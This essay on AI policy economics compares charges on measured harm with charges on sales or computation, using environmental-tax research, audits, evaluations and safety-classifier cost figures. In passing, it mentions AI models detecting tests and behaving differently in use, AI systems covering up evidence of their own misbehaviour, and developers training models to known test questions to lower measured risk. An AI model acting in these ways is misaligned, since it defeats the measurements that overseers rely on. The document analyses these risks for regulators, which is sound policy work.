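Most of the $34.90 gain comes from the safeguard. Installing it on all 100 units would prevent $60 of harm at a cost of $30, a gain of $30 even if sales stayed the same. The fall in sales adds the other $4.90.

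The charge on volume achieves less than a third of the net gain of the charge on harm, but it raises more than twice as much money, so a finance ministry might well prefer it. Customers would prefer the charge on harm because it adds $0.70 to the price instead of $1.

No other volume rate would do better. At $0.50 or $1.50 a unit, the net gain would be $7.50. The volume rate would have to be $3.28 a unit to bring the harm down to $34.40, as the charge on harm does, and that rate would eliminate almost two-thirds of sales. Customers would lose about $108 of value while harm fell by $65.60, so everyone together would be $42 worse off than with no charge.

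*The Cost-Effectiveness of Alternative Instruments for Environmental Protection in a Second-Best Setting* (Goulder, Parry and colleagues, 1999) found something similar for pollution. The costs of the instruments it compared differed markedly for small cuts in pollution but converged as the cuts approached 100 percent. The fuel tax was the one exception, probably because it can eliminate the pollution only by eliminating the fuel.

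The AI case assumes that the safeguard is all or nothing, so the developer installs it only if the charge on the $0.60 of avoided harm is more than $0.30, which requires a rate above $0.50 per dollar of harm. At $0.40, the developer would pay the charge instead, and the charge on harm would work exactly like a charge on volume. In the model of Fullerton and colleagues, producers adjust little by little, so even a small charge on harm makes production somewhat cleaner.

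The other assumption is that the developer passes on the whole cost to customers, which may not hold if it has market power or if its investors are willing to absorb losses. Suppose the investors absorbed the whole cost and the price didn't change. The charge on volume would then leave sales at 100 units and harm at $100, because it reduces harm only by raising the price customers pay. The charge on harm would still make the safeguard worth installing, which would reduce harm to $40.

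### When harm per unit is the same everywhere

As with fuel, the two charges have the same effect if every unit does the same harm and nobody can change that, because a charge on harm then has no substitution effect. If the law already required the safeguard, for example, each unit would cause $0.40 of harm. A charge of $0.40 per unit would then leave 86 units and $34.40 of harm, as the charge on harm did.

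A tax on what coal contains can suit one pollutant and not another. When Fullerton and colleagues wrote, removing carbon from a power station's exhaust produced so much solid waste that it was not economically feasible, so a tax on the carbon in the fuel was practically a tax on the carbon emitted. But companies could remove sulphur with scrubbers, and a tax on the sulphur in the fuel gave them no reason to do so.

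For AI, the closest equivalent to carbon in coal is the electricity a data centre draws from a given power supply, because the developer has little control over the harm from each kilowatt-hour once it has chosen the supply. Cyber misuse is more like sulphur, since a developer can reduce the harm per token by screening customers or blocking dangerous requests.

### When some units do more harm than others

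A charge on volume also works less well than a charge on harm if harm varies between units, even if nobody can reduce the harm per unit. Suppose two developers each sell 100 units, and sales respond to price as before. One developer's units do $0.20 of harm each and the other's do $1.80, so the average is $1.

A uniform charge of $1 a unit would cut each developer's sales by 20 units. At the first developer, this would prevent $4 of harm but cost customers $10 of value, a net loss of $6. At the second, it would prevent $36 of harm for the same $10, a net gain of $26. The combined gain would be $20. Charging each developer for its actual harm would gain $32.80, even if no customers switched to the safer product.

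The right average can also be hard to find. In the model of Fullerton and colleagues, where all producers are alike, it is the average harm per unit. Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, studied people who do different amounts of harm but pay the same price. If demand depends only on price, the best charge is an average of the harms, weighted most heavily toward the people whose demand responds most to price.

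This can make a big difference for AI misuse. Suppose that 95 of a developer's 100 units go to ordinary customers and do no harm, while 5 go to fraudsters and do $20 of harm each. The average harm is still $1 a unit. But if the price rises by $1, ordinary customers buy 19.9 fewer units and the fraudsters, who make a lot of money from each unit, buy only 0.1 fewer. Diamond's rule gives a charge of (19.9 × $0 + 0.1 × $20) ÷ 20, or $0.10. A charge of $1 would prevent $2 of harm and cost customers $10.

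A volume charge should be discounted if the people doing the harm hardly respond to the price, but not merely because it fails to encourage safer production. Where a few determined attackers cause most of the damage, as with much cybercrime, even the best volume charge may be too small to be worth collecting. In this case, its net gain would be 10 cents.

Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2018), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, show how to measure how much this kind of variation matters, using a regression that predicts the true harm from the taxed quantity. The regression's R² is the share of the variation in harm that the taxed quantity explains. Under certain conditions, it is also the share of the ideal tax's welfare gain that the imperfect policy can achieve.

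Their two studies of cars had very different results. In one, a well-designed policy based on older US fuel-economy ratings, which were noisier than the newer ones, could still achieve 95 percent of the gain. In the other, policies that ignored how far cars travel over their lifetimes achieved only a quarter to a third of the gain, because models with the same rating last for very different distances. Knittel and Sandler's figure for a fuel tax and local air pollution is similarly low, at less than a third.

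A charge on training computation doesn't depend on how much people use a model, just as those car policies didn't depend on mileage, so R² would probably be low for harms that come from use. Nobody could calculate R² today, because that would require measuring the true harm from many models.

### Evidence on cleaner production

In American manufacturing, the substitution effect seems to have been much larger than the output effect. Shapiro and Walker report in *Why is Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing Declining?* (2018) that the industry's air pollution fell by 60 percent between 1990 and 2008. Real output rose by 35 percent over the same years, according to Levinson's *A Direct Estimate of the Technique Effect*, so pollution per dollar of output fell by about 70 percent. Levinson attributes 90 percent of the clean-up to changes in production techniques.

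Shapiro and Walker attribute most of the fall in pollution to environmental regulation, which they express as an implicit pollution tax that doubled over the period. Much of that regulation wasn't literally a tax, so the figures are weaker evidence of what a tax alone would have achieved than of what producers can do when polluting costs more. Still, a charge on manufacturing output would have given producers no reason to make the changes that caused most of the fall.

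There is no comparable record for AI, but *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company supplies a language model and several competing firms build products on it. The firms could be travel agencies, for example, whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice. Both the supplier and the firms can pay for extra safety training, which makes such accidents rarer. The analysis covers everyday failures of this kind and leaves out catastrophic risks.

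Both effects appear in Tsoy's results. If the supplier charges by the token, the firms' costs rise with each sale, so they produce less and use fewer tokens. A flat subscription fee doesn't have this effect. Higher fines for accidents lead firms to invest more in safety, though the fines also reduce profits and might slow the adoption of AI.

A token tax would presumably act like other per-unit costs that safety work can't reduce, though Tsoy does not model one. When those costs rise, investment in safety stays the same or falls, because safety training costs the same however much a firm sells and so is worth less to a firm that sells less.

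Suppose that doubling the amount of safety data halves the accident rate. By Tsoy's formula for firms' investment, a firm would then want about 41 percent more safety training if accidents became twice as costly to it, and about 11 percent less if a token tax cut its sales by 20 percent. So where a firm already pays for some safety work because accidents hurt its reputation, a charge on volume could make each unit slightly more dangerous, whereas in the safeguard example it only failed to make the product safer.

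## Allowing for the cost and unreliability of measuring harm

The examples so far have left out the cost of measuring harm. In the safeguard example, the charge on harm produced a net gain of $34.90 and the charge on volume a net gain of $10, so the charge on harm is better only if measuring the harm costs less than $24.90. If measurement cost $30, the charge on harm would still be better than no charge, but its net gain would fall to $4.90, less than the $10 from the charge on volume. If measurement cost more than $34.90, the charge on harm would be worse than no charge.

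Measuring harm costs money, and a charge on harm also gives companies a reason to hide or understate the harm they cause.

### A firm that reports its own emissions

Schmutzler and Goulder model a firm that decides how much to produce, how much to emit and how much of its emissions to declare. The regulator can count the firm's output for free but must pay to check its emissions. The regulator sets one tax rate on output and another on declared emissions, and decides how closely to monitor the firm's emissions.

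Franckx and Kampas (2003), in a comment on *The choice between emission taxes and output taxes under imperfect monitoring*, use a slightly modified version of the firm's expected profit. With *s* for the rate on volume and *t* for the rate on harm, as before, it is:

*profit = (p − s) × q − C(q, E) − t × D − F(E, D, m)*

- **(p − s) × q** is what the firm earns from selling *q* units at price *p*, after paying the volume tax on each.
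- **C(q, E)** is the cost of production. It depends on real emissions, *E*, as well as output, because producing cleanly costs more.
- **t × D** is the emission tax. The firm pays it only on *D*, the emissions it declares.
- **F(E, D, m)** is the expected fine for a false declaration, meaning the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. It depends on real emissions, declared emissions and *m*, the regulator's monitoring effort.

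The firm declares another unit of emissions if this reduces the expected fine by more than the tax. It emits another unit if this saves more in production costs than it adds to the expected fine. The tax appears only in the first comparison, so it affects how much the firm declares, and the threat of a fine limits how much it emits. An unmonitored firm faces no such threat, so Schmutzler and Goulder assume that it behaves as if the tax did not exist.

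The regulator wants to maximize *B(q, E) − C(q, E) − M(m)*, where *B* is what people gain from the product and from a clean environment, and *M* is the cost of monitoring. The taxes drop out, as they did in the safeguard example.

Schmutzler and Goulder find that a tax on output alone is best when monitoring is expensive enough, the firm has few ways to cut emissions except by producing less, and there is "sufficiently high substitutability of the output". The last condition matters because people with good alternatives to a product lose little by buying less of it, so cutting output reduces harm without much loss to them.

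The safeguard example shows how much the last two conditions matter. In the second row below, the safeguard still costs $0.30 a unit but prevents $0.35 of harm instead of $0.60. In the third row, customers have better alternatives, so each $1 added to the price reduces sales by 80 units instead of 20.

| Case | Net gain, charge on harm | Net gain, charge on volume | Most that monitoring can cost before volume wins |
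|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $34.90 | $10.00 | $24.90 |
| Weaker safeguard | $14.03 | $10.00 | $4.03 |
| Better alternatives | $49.60 | $40.00 | $9.60 |

AI developers can reduce misuse without selling less, so the second condition probably fails for misuse. Whether the third holds will vary by customer. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes can easily go back to a cookbook, but a company that has rebuilt its customer service around a model would struggle to stop using it.

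### Why a mixture may be best

Franckx and Kampas find that, with the profit formula above, the best policy always combines an emission tax with an output tax. A regulator that has to pay for monitoring can't bring both output and emissions to their ideal levels with an emission tax alone, and adding an output tax reduces the remaining error.

The result depends on the fine meeting three conditions. At the best outcome, declaring more must lower the expected fine, and each further unit declared must lower it by less than the one before. Declaring more must also not change how much one more unit of real emissions adds to the fine. Franckx and Kampas acknowledge that nothing guarantees these conditions. A natural kind of fine, one that depends only on the gap between real and declared emissions, can't meet both the second and the third, because declaring one more unit has the same effect on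 the fine as emitting one unit less.

Their case against a pure volume tax is also less convincing than their case against a pure emission tax. They assume the regulator can choose the level of emissions even when nobody is monitoring, but the firm would then choose it. In the safeguard example, if the minimum effective monitoring cost $30, a volume charge with no monitoring would be better than any mixture. Schmutzler and Goulder's more general conclusion, that either a mixture or a pure volume tax can be best, is safer.

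Cremer and Gahvari (2002), in *Imperfect observability of emissions and second-best emission and output taxes*, work out how high each part of a mixture should be. They distinguish the rate written in the law from the **effective rate**, which is what a firm expects to pay per unit of real emissions once it has hidden some of them and risked a fine:

*effective rate = legal rate × share declared + expected fine per unit of emissions*

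They show that the effective rate should be lower than the full damage. Suppose a unit of emissions does $1 of damage, and cutting emissions by one more unit takes 10 cents of extra enforcement. Society then gains only 90 cents from the cut, before counting the firm's costs, so the effective rate should be 90 cents. Lehmann (2008), in *Using a Policy Mix for Pollution Control*, credits a 1974 paper by Downing and Watson with a similar point, that the best level of clean-up is lower when enforcement costs money.

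The legal rate may still have to be higher than the damage. If the firm declared half its emissions and expected fines of 30 cents per unit emitted, the legal rate would have to be $1.20 for the effective rate to be 90 cents (half of $1.20, plus 30 cents).

A volume tax then covers the missing 10 cents, at least where the government can raise its other revenue without distorting anyone's choices. If each unit of output causes 0.4 units of emissions, the volume tax should be 10 cents × 0.4, or 4 cents per unit of output. For each unit, customers pay 36 cents through the emission tax and 4 cents through the volume tax, for a total of 40 cents, equal to the harm that unit causes.

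Cremer and Gahvari conclude that effective rates should differ between industries because enforcement costs do. For AI, this would justify a lower effective rate on risks that are harder to verify, even if the expected damage is the same, with a higher volume tax to compensate. But they assume that nobody evades the volume tax and that an inspection always reveals a firm's true emissions. The second assumption is a poor fit for most AI risks.

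### Checking a few firms and fining the cheats

A regulator doesn't need to inspect every firm every year. Suppose that inspecting the developer in the safeguard example costs $40, more than the charge on harm could gain. If the regulator inspects in one year out of five, chosen at random, the average cost falls to $8 a year. If the fine is slightly more than five times the charge that the developer has hidden, hiding a dollar costs the developer more than a dollar on average, so it does better to report honestly. The net gain is then $34.90 − $8, or $26.90, still far more than the $10 from a charge on volume.

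High fines deter only companies that can pay them, though. A developer that depends on continued funding from its investors might not survive a fine of five times its annual charge, and if it expects to go bankrupt anyway, a larger fine would not deter it further.

A regulator with a limited budget also has to choose which firms to inspect. *Optimal Enforcement Policy and Firms’ Emissions and Compliance with Environmental Taxes* (2004) finds that a regulator trying to minimise emissions should concentrate on firms that are easiest to monitor and those that gain least from polluting. Unless its budget is very large, some firms will meet the environmental objective but all will evade the tax. When the chance of an inspection is small, a firm pollutes somewhat less but still declares nothing, and it starts to report more honestly only when an inspection is more likely. A charge on harm might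 therefore reduce harm while raising much less money than the finance ministry expected.

The advice to start with the firms that are easiest to monitor suits AI poorly, because those are the developers that already give outsiders access. A regulator that followed it would inspect them most and leave the secretive ones alone.

Monitoring costs are highest when polluters are numerous and mobile, as cars are, according to work that Lehmann reviews. The companies that build the most capable AI models are few and large, more like power stations. But once a developer has published a model's weights, monitoring everyone who runs a copy is more like monitoring cars, so a regulator would do better to assess the model before its release.

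### What could serve as a meter for AI risk

The nearest things to a meter for AI risk are capability evaluations, audits and incident reports.

**Capability evaluations** give a model a set of tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and score the results. The computation doesn't have to be expensive. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model and allowed up to $10,000 per run, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but careful checking showed that their gains were random noise.

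Some results are very imprecise. METR also estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the estimate for one model in early 2026 could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. A charge proportional to this estimate would be 13 times as high at the top of the range as at the bottom. METR has since worked on better tests, but even an exact measure of task length would be only a rough guide to risk.

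Other errors don't average out over many tests. Models can increasingly detect tests, and a model that behaves well in one may behave differently in ordinary use. Scores can also overstate a model's capability. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that models can finish. He attributes part of the gap to benchmarks mostly using tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong.

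Audits examine the company as well as the model, including the company's security, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions about safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice. The second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to confidential information and less reliance on what the company says. The top two are not yet feasible, and only at the highest could auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

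That gap matters more for a charge than for a voluntary review. A company that invites auditors in may have little to gain from misleading them, but under a charge of $1 per dollar of harm, it would save a dollar for every dollar of harm the auditors missed.

Even a company's good-faith account of its own risks can be weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about its use of the model, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. A regulator that based a charge on the report alone might therefore have set the right amount without adequate evidence for it.

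Outsiders often can't check the evidence. That report relied substantially on non-public material, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. From August to October 2026, METR staff had deep access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch reposted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. A tax authority could insist on seeing all the evidence, but rivals who suspected that Anthropic's bill was too low couldn't check it.

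Audits also tend to state their findings in words, but a charge on harm has to be calculated from a number. In a report that METR reviewed in 2025, Anthropic described the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models as very low but not negligible. Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage. If "very low" means one chance in a million, the expected harm is $1 million. If it means one in 10,000, the expected harm is $100 million. Both readings are reasonable, and a developer would have its lawyers argue for the lower figure.

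**Incident reports** record things that actually happened, but they are of little use for catastrophes, because the government needs to charge for that risk before the first catastrophe occurs. The reports also vary greatly in importance. Brundage and colleagues went through the 300 most recent entries in the public AI Incident Database and found cases as minor as invented citations in a machine-learning book.

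Charging by the number of reported incidents would also penalize developers for monitoring their systems well. Suppose two developers each have ten incidents a year. One has good monitoring and finds eight, while the other finds two. The more careful developer would pay four times as much. Brundage and colleagues count mandatory incident reporting among the reasons for aviation's strong safety record, and they note that good reporting depends on protection from retaliation. A charge on each report would discourage good reporting.

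Developers may also miss incidents unintentionally. METR's *Updates* reports that in 2026 outside testers spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and later did the same at OpenAI, finding new vulnerabilities at both companies. METR has also warned that AI systems are beginning to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, which would make incident counts least reliable for the systems that most need monitoring.

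### Cost and coverage

Prices for outside assessments are hard to find because companies usually arrange them through confidential contracts, but METR's finances give some idea of the cost. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR had about 30 staff in April 2026 and received free computing credits, but no money, from the companies whose models it tested. By August it had raised commitments of around $71 million over six months to fund all its work. That is about 1 percent of what Anthropic spent on computation in 2025.

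If a developer did $1 billion of harm a year and the other proportions in the safeguard example stayed the same, a charge on harm would be worthwhile if measurement cost less than $249 million a year. That is more than three times what METR raised in six months, so measurement looks affordable for any harm large enough to justify a special charge. Skilled assessors are harder to find than funding, and Brundage and colleagues list increasing their number without lowering quality among the most urgent problems.

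Outside assessment covers some developers much more than others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a one-month pilot in early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. But all five of METR's reviews of company risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026 concerned Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues found that participation in outside assessment was voluntary and concentrated among a few developers, and that most assessors had no more access than an ordinary customer. A charge on harm would need either compulsory assessment or a default rate for developers that no one had assessed.

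Assessments also go out of date. Developers often update their systems without giving assessors a chance to retest them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. A charge based on an annual audit could therefore reflect an outdated version of the system for most of the year. Automatic monitoring between audits would help, but it would add to the cost.

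### When the reading is wrong

A charge on harm can still work when individual measurements are wrong. Suppose the regulator's test is right on average, but any one result is equally likely to be 50 percent too high or 50 percent too low. The safeguard still reduces the average charge from $1 to $0.40 a unit, so a developer that cares only about its average costs will install it, just as it would with a perfect test. Imprecise estimates like METR's 5 to 66 hours are therefore less of an obstacle than they seem, provided the errors don't depend on what the developer does. They might still matter to a small company that could not survive one excessive charge.

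The outcome is worse if the test understates improvements. Suppose the safeguard prevents $0.60 of harm but measured harm falls by only $0.25. The developer would spend $0.30 to save $0.25, so it leaves the safeguard out and pays the full $1. Sales fall to 80 units and the net gain is $10, the same as under a charge on volume, but the government has also paid for the monitoring.

The worst case is a reading that the developer can lower without reducing the harm. The developer might train the model to do well on the regulator's known test questions, or tune its filters to block the phrases that testers use. Suppose this costs $0.10 a unit and lowers the reading to $0.40, as the safeguard would, and that doing both lowers it no further. With the safeguard, the developer pays $0.30 plus a charge of $0.40, or $0.70 a unit. Lowering only the reading costs $0.10 plus the same charge, or $0.50,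 so the developer does that instead.

The price rises by $0.50 and sales fall by 10 units, to 90. Each unit still does $1 of harm, so the total is $90, which is $10 less than with no charge. But the developer has spent 90 × $0.10 = $9 on lowering the measured harm, and the customers who stopped buying have lost 10 × $0.25 = $2.50 of value. Society is therefore $1.50 worse off, even before paying for the monitoring. The official figures would show harm of only $36, so the government might well believe the policy had worked.

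A government that doesn't know whether developers can fake the reading can still compare the two charges. If *f* is the chance that they can, the expected net gain from the charge on harm is:

*34.90 × (1 − f) − 1.50 × f − cost of monitoring*

If monitoring is free, this beats the $10 from the charge on volume as long as *f* is below about 68 percent. If monitoring costs $10, *f* must be below about 41 percent. Few people would put the chance as high as 41 percent for carbon from metered electricity, but that doesn't seem high for the safeguards on a model whose developer knows the test in advance.

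The regulator can lower that chance by making a false reading more expensive. It could keep its test questions secret and change them often, or examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers. In the example, the developer installs the safeguard once a false reading costs more than 30 cents a unit, even if cheating is still possible.

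## Deciding when no one knows how cheaply harm can be reduced

In the safeguard example, the government knew that the safeguard cost 30 cents a unit and prevented 60 cents of harm. Real governments know much less, and developers often don't know what a safeguard will cost until they have built it. A government deciding whether to charge for harm or for volume therefore has to guess how much harm developers can prevent cheaply.

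### What developers can do, and what it costs

Besides training less or selling less, a developer can reduce harm in several ways:

| Measure | Harm it reduces | Main cost | Would a charge on computation raise the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening requests and answers | Misuse | Computation, and harmless requests refused | Yes |
| Releasing a model in stages | Misuse and accidents | Delayed sales | No |
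| Better security | Theft of the model's weights | Staff and equipment | Hardly |
| Safety research | Accidents and loss of control | Staff, and computation for experiments | Yes |
| Cleaner power | Carbon emissions | More expensive electricity | No |

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures for screening. Anthropic's classifiers are models that check users' requests and the main model's answers, and block dangerous material. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the version described that February added 23.7 percent to the computation needed to run the main model. It also refused an extra 0.38 percent of harmless requests, although in a sample of 5,000 conversations this increase could have been due to chance. An earlier prototype used so much computation and refused so many harmless requests that Anthropic thought it might not be practical to deploy.

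About a year later, the added computation had fallen to roughly 1 percent, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The new system runs a check that needs very little computation on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper describing the system, puts its added computation at 3.5 percent of the old system's, which works out at about 0.8 percent of the computation needed to run the main model. The new system refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary requests.

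OpenAI uses a model that reasons about written safety rules before deciding whether to block something. In some launches, this took as much as 16 percent of total computation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). OpenAI often launches a model with strict rules and a lot of checking, then adjusts the rules as it learns more about the risks. The cost of screening at launch may therefore be a poor guide to its cost a year later.

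A regulator still relying on Anthropic's February 2025 figure in early 2026 would have overestimated the cost of screening more than twentyfold. But screening is only one kind of safeguard, and these figures don't show that security or safety research will become cheaper at a similar rate.

### A charge on computation also taxes safeguards

Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on computation to serve its customers, and the government charges 10 percent of the cost of all computation. Without screening, the developer owes $10 million a year. With the 2025 classifiers, it would spend $123.7 million on computation and owe $12.37 million, so using the classifiers would add $2.37 million to its annual charge. The 2026 version would add about $100,000.

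A charge on computation therefore does slightly worse than a charge on tokens sold, which doesn't make the safeguard more expensive. This assumes the law counts only the tokens billed to customers. If it counted every token any model processed, it would also count the tokens that the screening models read.

The government could exempt computation used for safety, but someone would have to decide what qualifies. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may also make it better at following ordinary instructions, and a developer would have good reason to label the whole training run as safety work.

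If the charge is meant to cover the cost of carbon or strain on the power grid, exempting screening would be a mistake, because screening uses electricity too.

### Betting on a safeguard that may not exist

Suppose the government doesn't know whether the 30-cent safeguard is possible. Let *a* be the chance that it is, and let monitoring cost $10 either way. If the safeguard is possible, the charge on harm has a net gain of $34.90 − $10, or $24.90. If it isn't, the charge on harm works like a charge on volume and gains $10, which the cost of monitoring cancels out. The expected net gain is:

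*24.90 × a + 0 × (1 − a)*

The charge on volume gains $10 in either case and doesn't require monitoring harm. The charge on harm is therefore the better choice if *a* is greater than 10 ÷ 24.90, or about 0.40.

That threshold rises in proportion to the cost of monitoring. The government would need to be 20 percent sure if monitoring cost $5, and about 80 percent sure if it cost $20.

Only safeguards that developers would not install without a charge on harm should count towards *a*. Anthropic made its classifiers cheaper without one, presumably because it wanted to use them anyway. A government that counted every cheap safeguard would overestimate how much its charge could reduce harm.

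The government can also learn by trying the charge on harm for a year. Suppose *a* is only 0.2. The charge on harm then has an expected gain of about $5 that year, $5 less than the charge on volume. If the safeguard turns out to be possible, the government can keep the charge on harm, which gains $14.90 more than the charge on volume in every later year. If not, it can switch to the charge on volume. The expected benefit is 20 percent of $14.90, or about $3 a year, so the trial recovers the expected $5 loss within two more years. This assumes that a year is long enough for developers to find the safeguard and that changing the tax costs nothing.

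Only the charge on harm rewards the invention of new safeguards. Suppose an outside firm could invent the 30-cent safeguard and license it to the developer. Under a charge of $1 per dollar of harm, the safeguard would save the developer 60 cents a unit in charges and cost 30 cents a unit, so the developer would pay up to 30 cents a unit for the licence. At that fee, the price would still rise by $1 and sales would fall to 80 units, so the inventor would earn $24 a year. Under a charge on volume, the licence would be worth nothing because the safeguard would not reduce the charge.

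The reward for reducing harm depends on how the regulator estimates harm. If developers get a discount only for safeguards on an official list, a new safeguard earns nothing until the regulator adds it. Faivre and Cen mention tax credits for companies that meet safety benchmarks, and warn that credits make a tax more complicated and invite gaming. A credit for passing a benchmark also gives a developer no reason to do better than the pass mark.

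### A charge or a limit?

A government that is unsure what abatement costs could limit harm instead of charging for it. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares the two approaches. Its "quantity" is a required amount of some good, such as clean air. For AI, that would be a required amount of abatement, not the volume of tokens or computation on which a charge might be levied.

If the government knew all the costs and benefits, it could get the same result with a charge on harm or a limit on it, but the results can differ when it is unsure of the costs. Under a charge, developers reduce harm until the next reduction would cost more than the charge, so the government knows the most they will pay for each reduction but not how much harm will remain. Under a limit, it knows how much harm will remain but not what developers will have to pay to meet the limit.

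Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, restates the comparison with straight-line costs and benefits. For a single period, his result is:

*advantage of the charge = σ² × (c − b) ÷ (2 × c²)*

- **σ²** is the variance of the cost of one more unit of abatement, which measures how unsure the government is.
- **c** is how much more each further unit costs than the one before.
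- **b** is how much less each further unit is worth than the one before.

The charge is better if *c* is larger than *b*, and the limit is better if *b* is larger. The government's uncertainty affects only how much the choice matters.

Suppose the government expects the 50th unit of abatement to cost $50 and to be worth $50. Each further unit costs $1 more than the last, so *c* is 1. The actual cost is equally likely to be $10 a unit higher or $10 lower than expected, so σ² is 10², or 100. A limit produces 50 units in either case. A charge of $50 produces 60 units if the cost is lower and 40 if it is higher.

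If the value of abatement falls by only 20 cents with each additional unit, this flexibility is useful, and the charge is better by 100 × (1 − 0.2) ÷ 2, or $40. If the value falls by $3 with each additional unit, the same calculation gives 100 × (1 − 3) ÷ 2, or −$100, so the limit is better by $100. In this second case, when abatement is expensive, the charge leaves out ten units that would have cost $550 but prevented $650 of harm.

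The case for a limit is strongest when damage rises sharply past some point, because *b* is then very large around that point. Weitzman gives the example of a river just clean enough for swimming, where a little more pollution does a lot of damage. He also describes a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering each airline to supply some would be inefficient, because their costs differ, but it would be better than offering a price and getting too few.

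The harm from AI may rise sharply once a model's capabilities pass a certain point. A model that explains some of the steps in making a biological weapon may do little harm, while one that explains all of them could do enormous harm. If safeguards cost more than the government expected when it set the charge, a developer might pay the charge and release the more dangerous model without them. A ban on releasing that model without safeguards would not require the government to estimate their cost correctly.

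Carbon is the opposite case because it does damage by building up over many decades. Five or ten years of emissions add only a tiny fraction to the total, so each further tonne does almost the same damage as the last. Weitzman notes that research on climate policy therefore strongly favours a charge. An AI company could reasonably face both a charge for its data centres' carbon and a limit on its most dangerous releases.

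The formula leaves out uncertainty about the harm itself, which reduces the accuracy of both methods equally as long as the harm is unrelated to the cost of abatement. For AI the two may well be related, since a more capable model could be both more dangerous and harder to make safe. That would favour a limit, because under a charge developers do less abatement when it is expensive, which would then be when it is needed most.

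A charge has a greater advantage over a limit when there are many producers with different costs, because those that can reduce harm cheaply then make most of the reductions. This advantage is probably small for the few companies that build the most capable models, because they use similar methods. A government could also get much of it under a limit by letting companies trade permits, as *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes.

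A limit or a required safeguard can also be the better choice when harm is hard to measure. It is hard to record how much pollution seeps out of an open-pit mine, as Weitzman points out, but fairly easy to check whether the mine has adopted the required technology. Similarly, a regulator can more easily check that a developer has switched on its filters than quantify the remaining risk.

The formula is an approximation for modest uncertainty, so it isn't suited to calculating the advantage of a limit on catastrophic risk. It is more useful for deciding which harms call for a limit. A government can also combine a charge with upper and lower limits, and the best such combination does at least as well as either a charge or a limit alone.

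### When the developer is more optimistic than the regulator

Developers and regulators may also disagree about how much harm a model will do. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles study this problem in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Even pioneers of the field disagree. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have dismissed such concerns as overblown.

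In the model, one developer sells an AI product to some or all of a population of identical households. Using the product may harm people who didn't buy it. The developer is at least as optimistic about this harm as the regulator, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic the developer is.

Suppose the product would be worth $60 million to its users, and the developer can charge them that much. The regulator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the product will do $1 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $100 million. The developer thinks the chance is 1 percent.

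**With a charge on realised harm**, the developer would owe $1 billion if the harm occurred. It expects to pay only $10 million, so it releases the product. By the regulator's estimate, society loses $40 million on average. If the developer agreed with the regulator that the chance of harm was 10 percent, it would expect to pay $100 million and would keep the product off the market.

Limited liability can cause the same failure even if everyone agrees about the risk. If the developer could pay at most its $60 million in revenue, a 10 percent chance of a disaster would cost it only $6 million on average, and it would release the product. Insurance might cover the rest of the damage, but Guerreiro and colleagues cite reports that major insurers want to exclude AI liabilities from companies' policies.

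**With a charge on expected harm**, the developer must pay $100 million before release, whatever it believes. Even if it can pay no more than its revenue, the charge would take everything it earned, so it doesn't release the product. This fixes the decision about full release, at least in the example, but not the decision about how large a trial to run.

### Choosing the size of a trial

In the model, a developer can sell the product to a limited number of people and see what happens before a full release. A larger trial is more likely to produce useful results, but it also exposes more people to harm. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that:

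*chance of results = (users in the trial ÷ users needed for certainty)^α*

Here α is between 0 and 1. A low α means that even a small trial has a good chance of producing results.

Suppose that α is 0.5 and that a trial of 1 million users would be certain to produce results. The regulator estimates that each trial user does $10 more harm than good, and that the results would be worth $10 million because they might show that the product is safe enough for everyone. A trial of 250,000 users would then do $2.5 million in net harm and have a 50 percent chance of producing results, for an expected value of $5 million. The expected net gain would be $2.5 million, the most that a trial of any size could achieve.

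A charge on expected harm makes the developer bear the $10 loss on each trial user. But an optimistic developer also expects the results to be good, so it values them more highly than the regulator does and wants a larger trial:

| Who chooses | Value placed on the results | Users in the trial | Chance of results | Cost of the trial | Net gain by the regulator's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
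| Regulator | $10 million | 250,000 | 50% | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Optimistic developer | $12 million | 360,000 | 60% | $3.6 million | $2.4 million |
| Very optimistic developer | $20 million | 1,000,000 | 100% | $10 million | $0 |

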